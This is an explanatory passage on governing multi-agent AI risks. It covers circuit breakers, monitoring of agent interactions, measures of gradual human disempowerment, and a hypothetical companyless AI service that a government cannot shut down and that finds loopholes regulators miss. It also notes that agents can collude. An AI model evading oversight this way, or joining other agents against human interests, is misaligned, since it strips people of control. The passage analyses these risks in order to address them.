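**Circuit breakers** can pause activity without anyone having to decide who is at fault. The Chicago exchange paused trading this way in the Flash Crash, and a payment network or a marketplace for AI agents could do something similar. Circuit breakers work only where activity passes through a point that someone controls, and only against sudden changes. If people's share of national income fell by one percentage point a year, no single day's change would be large enough to trigger one.

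**Monitoring interactions** can detect slower problems. Hammond and colleagues suggest giving agents identifiers, mapping which AI systems depend on one another and testing different companies' agents together. Companies may be reluctant to share their products with rivals, so governments might have to organise the tests. Kulveit and colleagues would track the gradual loss of human influence by measuring AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They also propose taxing revenue from AI and requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but expect such limits to be temporary because anyone who evades them gains an advantage. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

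Aligning individual models is still worthwhile, because a well-aligned agent might refuse to join an attack that another agent proposed, even if no regulator was watching. But aligning each model would not solve the fishing problem on its own, since five agents could each serve their owners faithfully and together empty the lake.

The two kinds of remedy may also become harder to separate. Alexander imagines a ride-hailing service that runs without a company, takes payment in cryptocurrency and rewards anyone who lends it a computer. A government could arrest the programmer, but the service would continue. He probably underestimates how many ways a government could obstruct it, because drivers would still need phones, maps and somewhere to spend their earnings. His larger point is more persuasive. Fines and inspections work on today's companies because their managers fear punishment and regulators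 can usually understand what they are doing. A company run by a program far more capable than its regulators could find loopholes they had never considered, and controlling it would again depend on aligning a single model.
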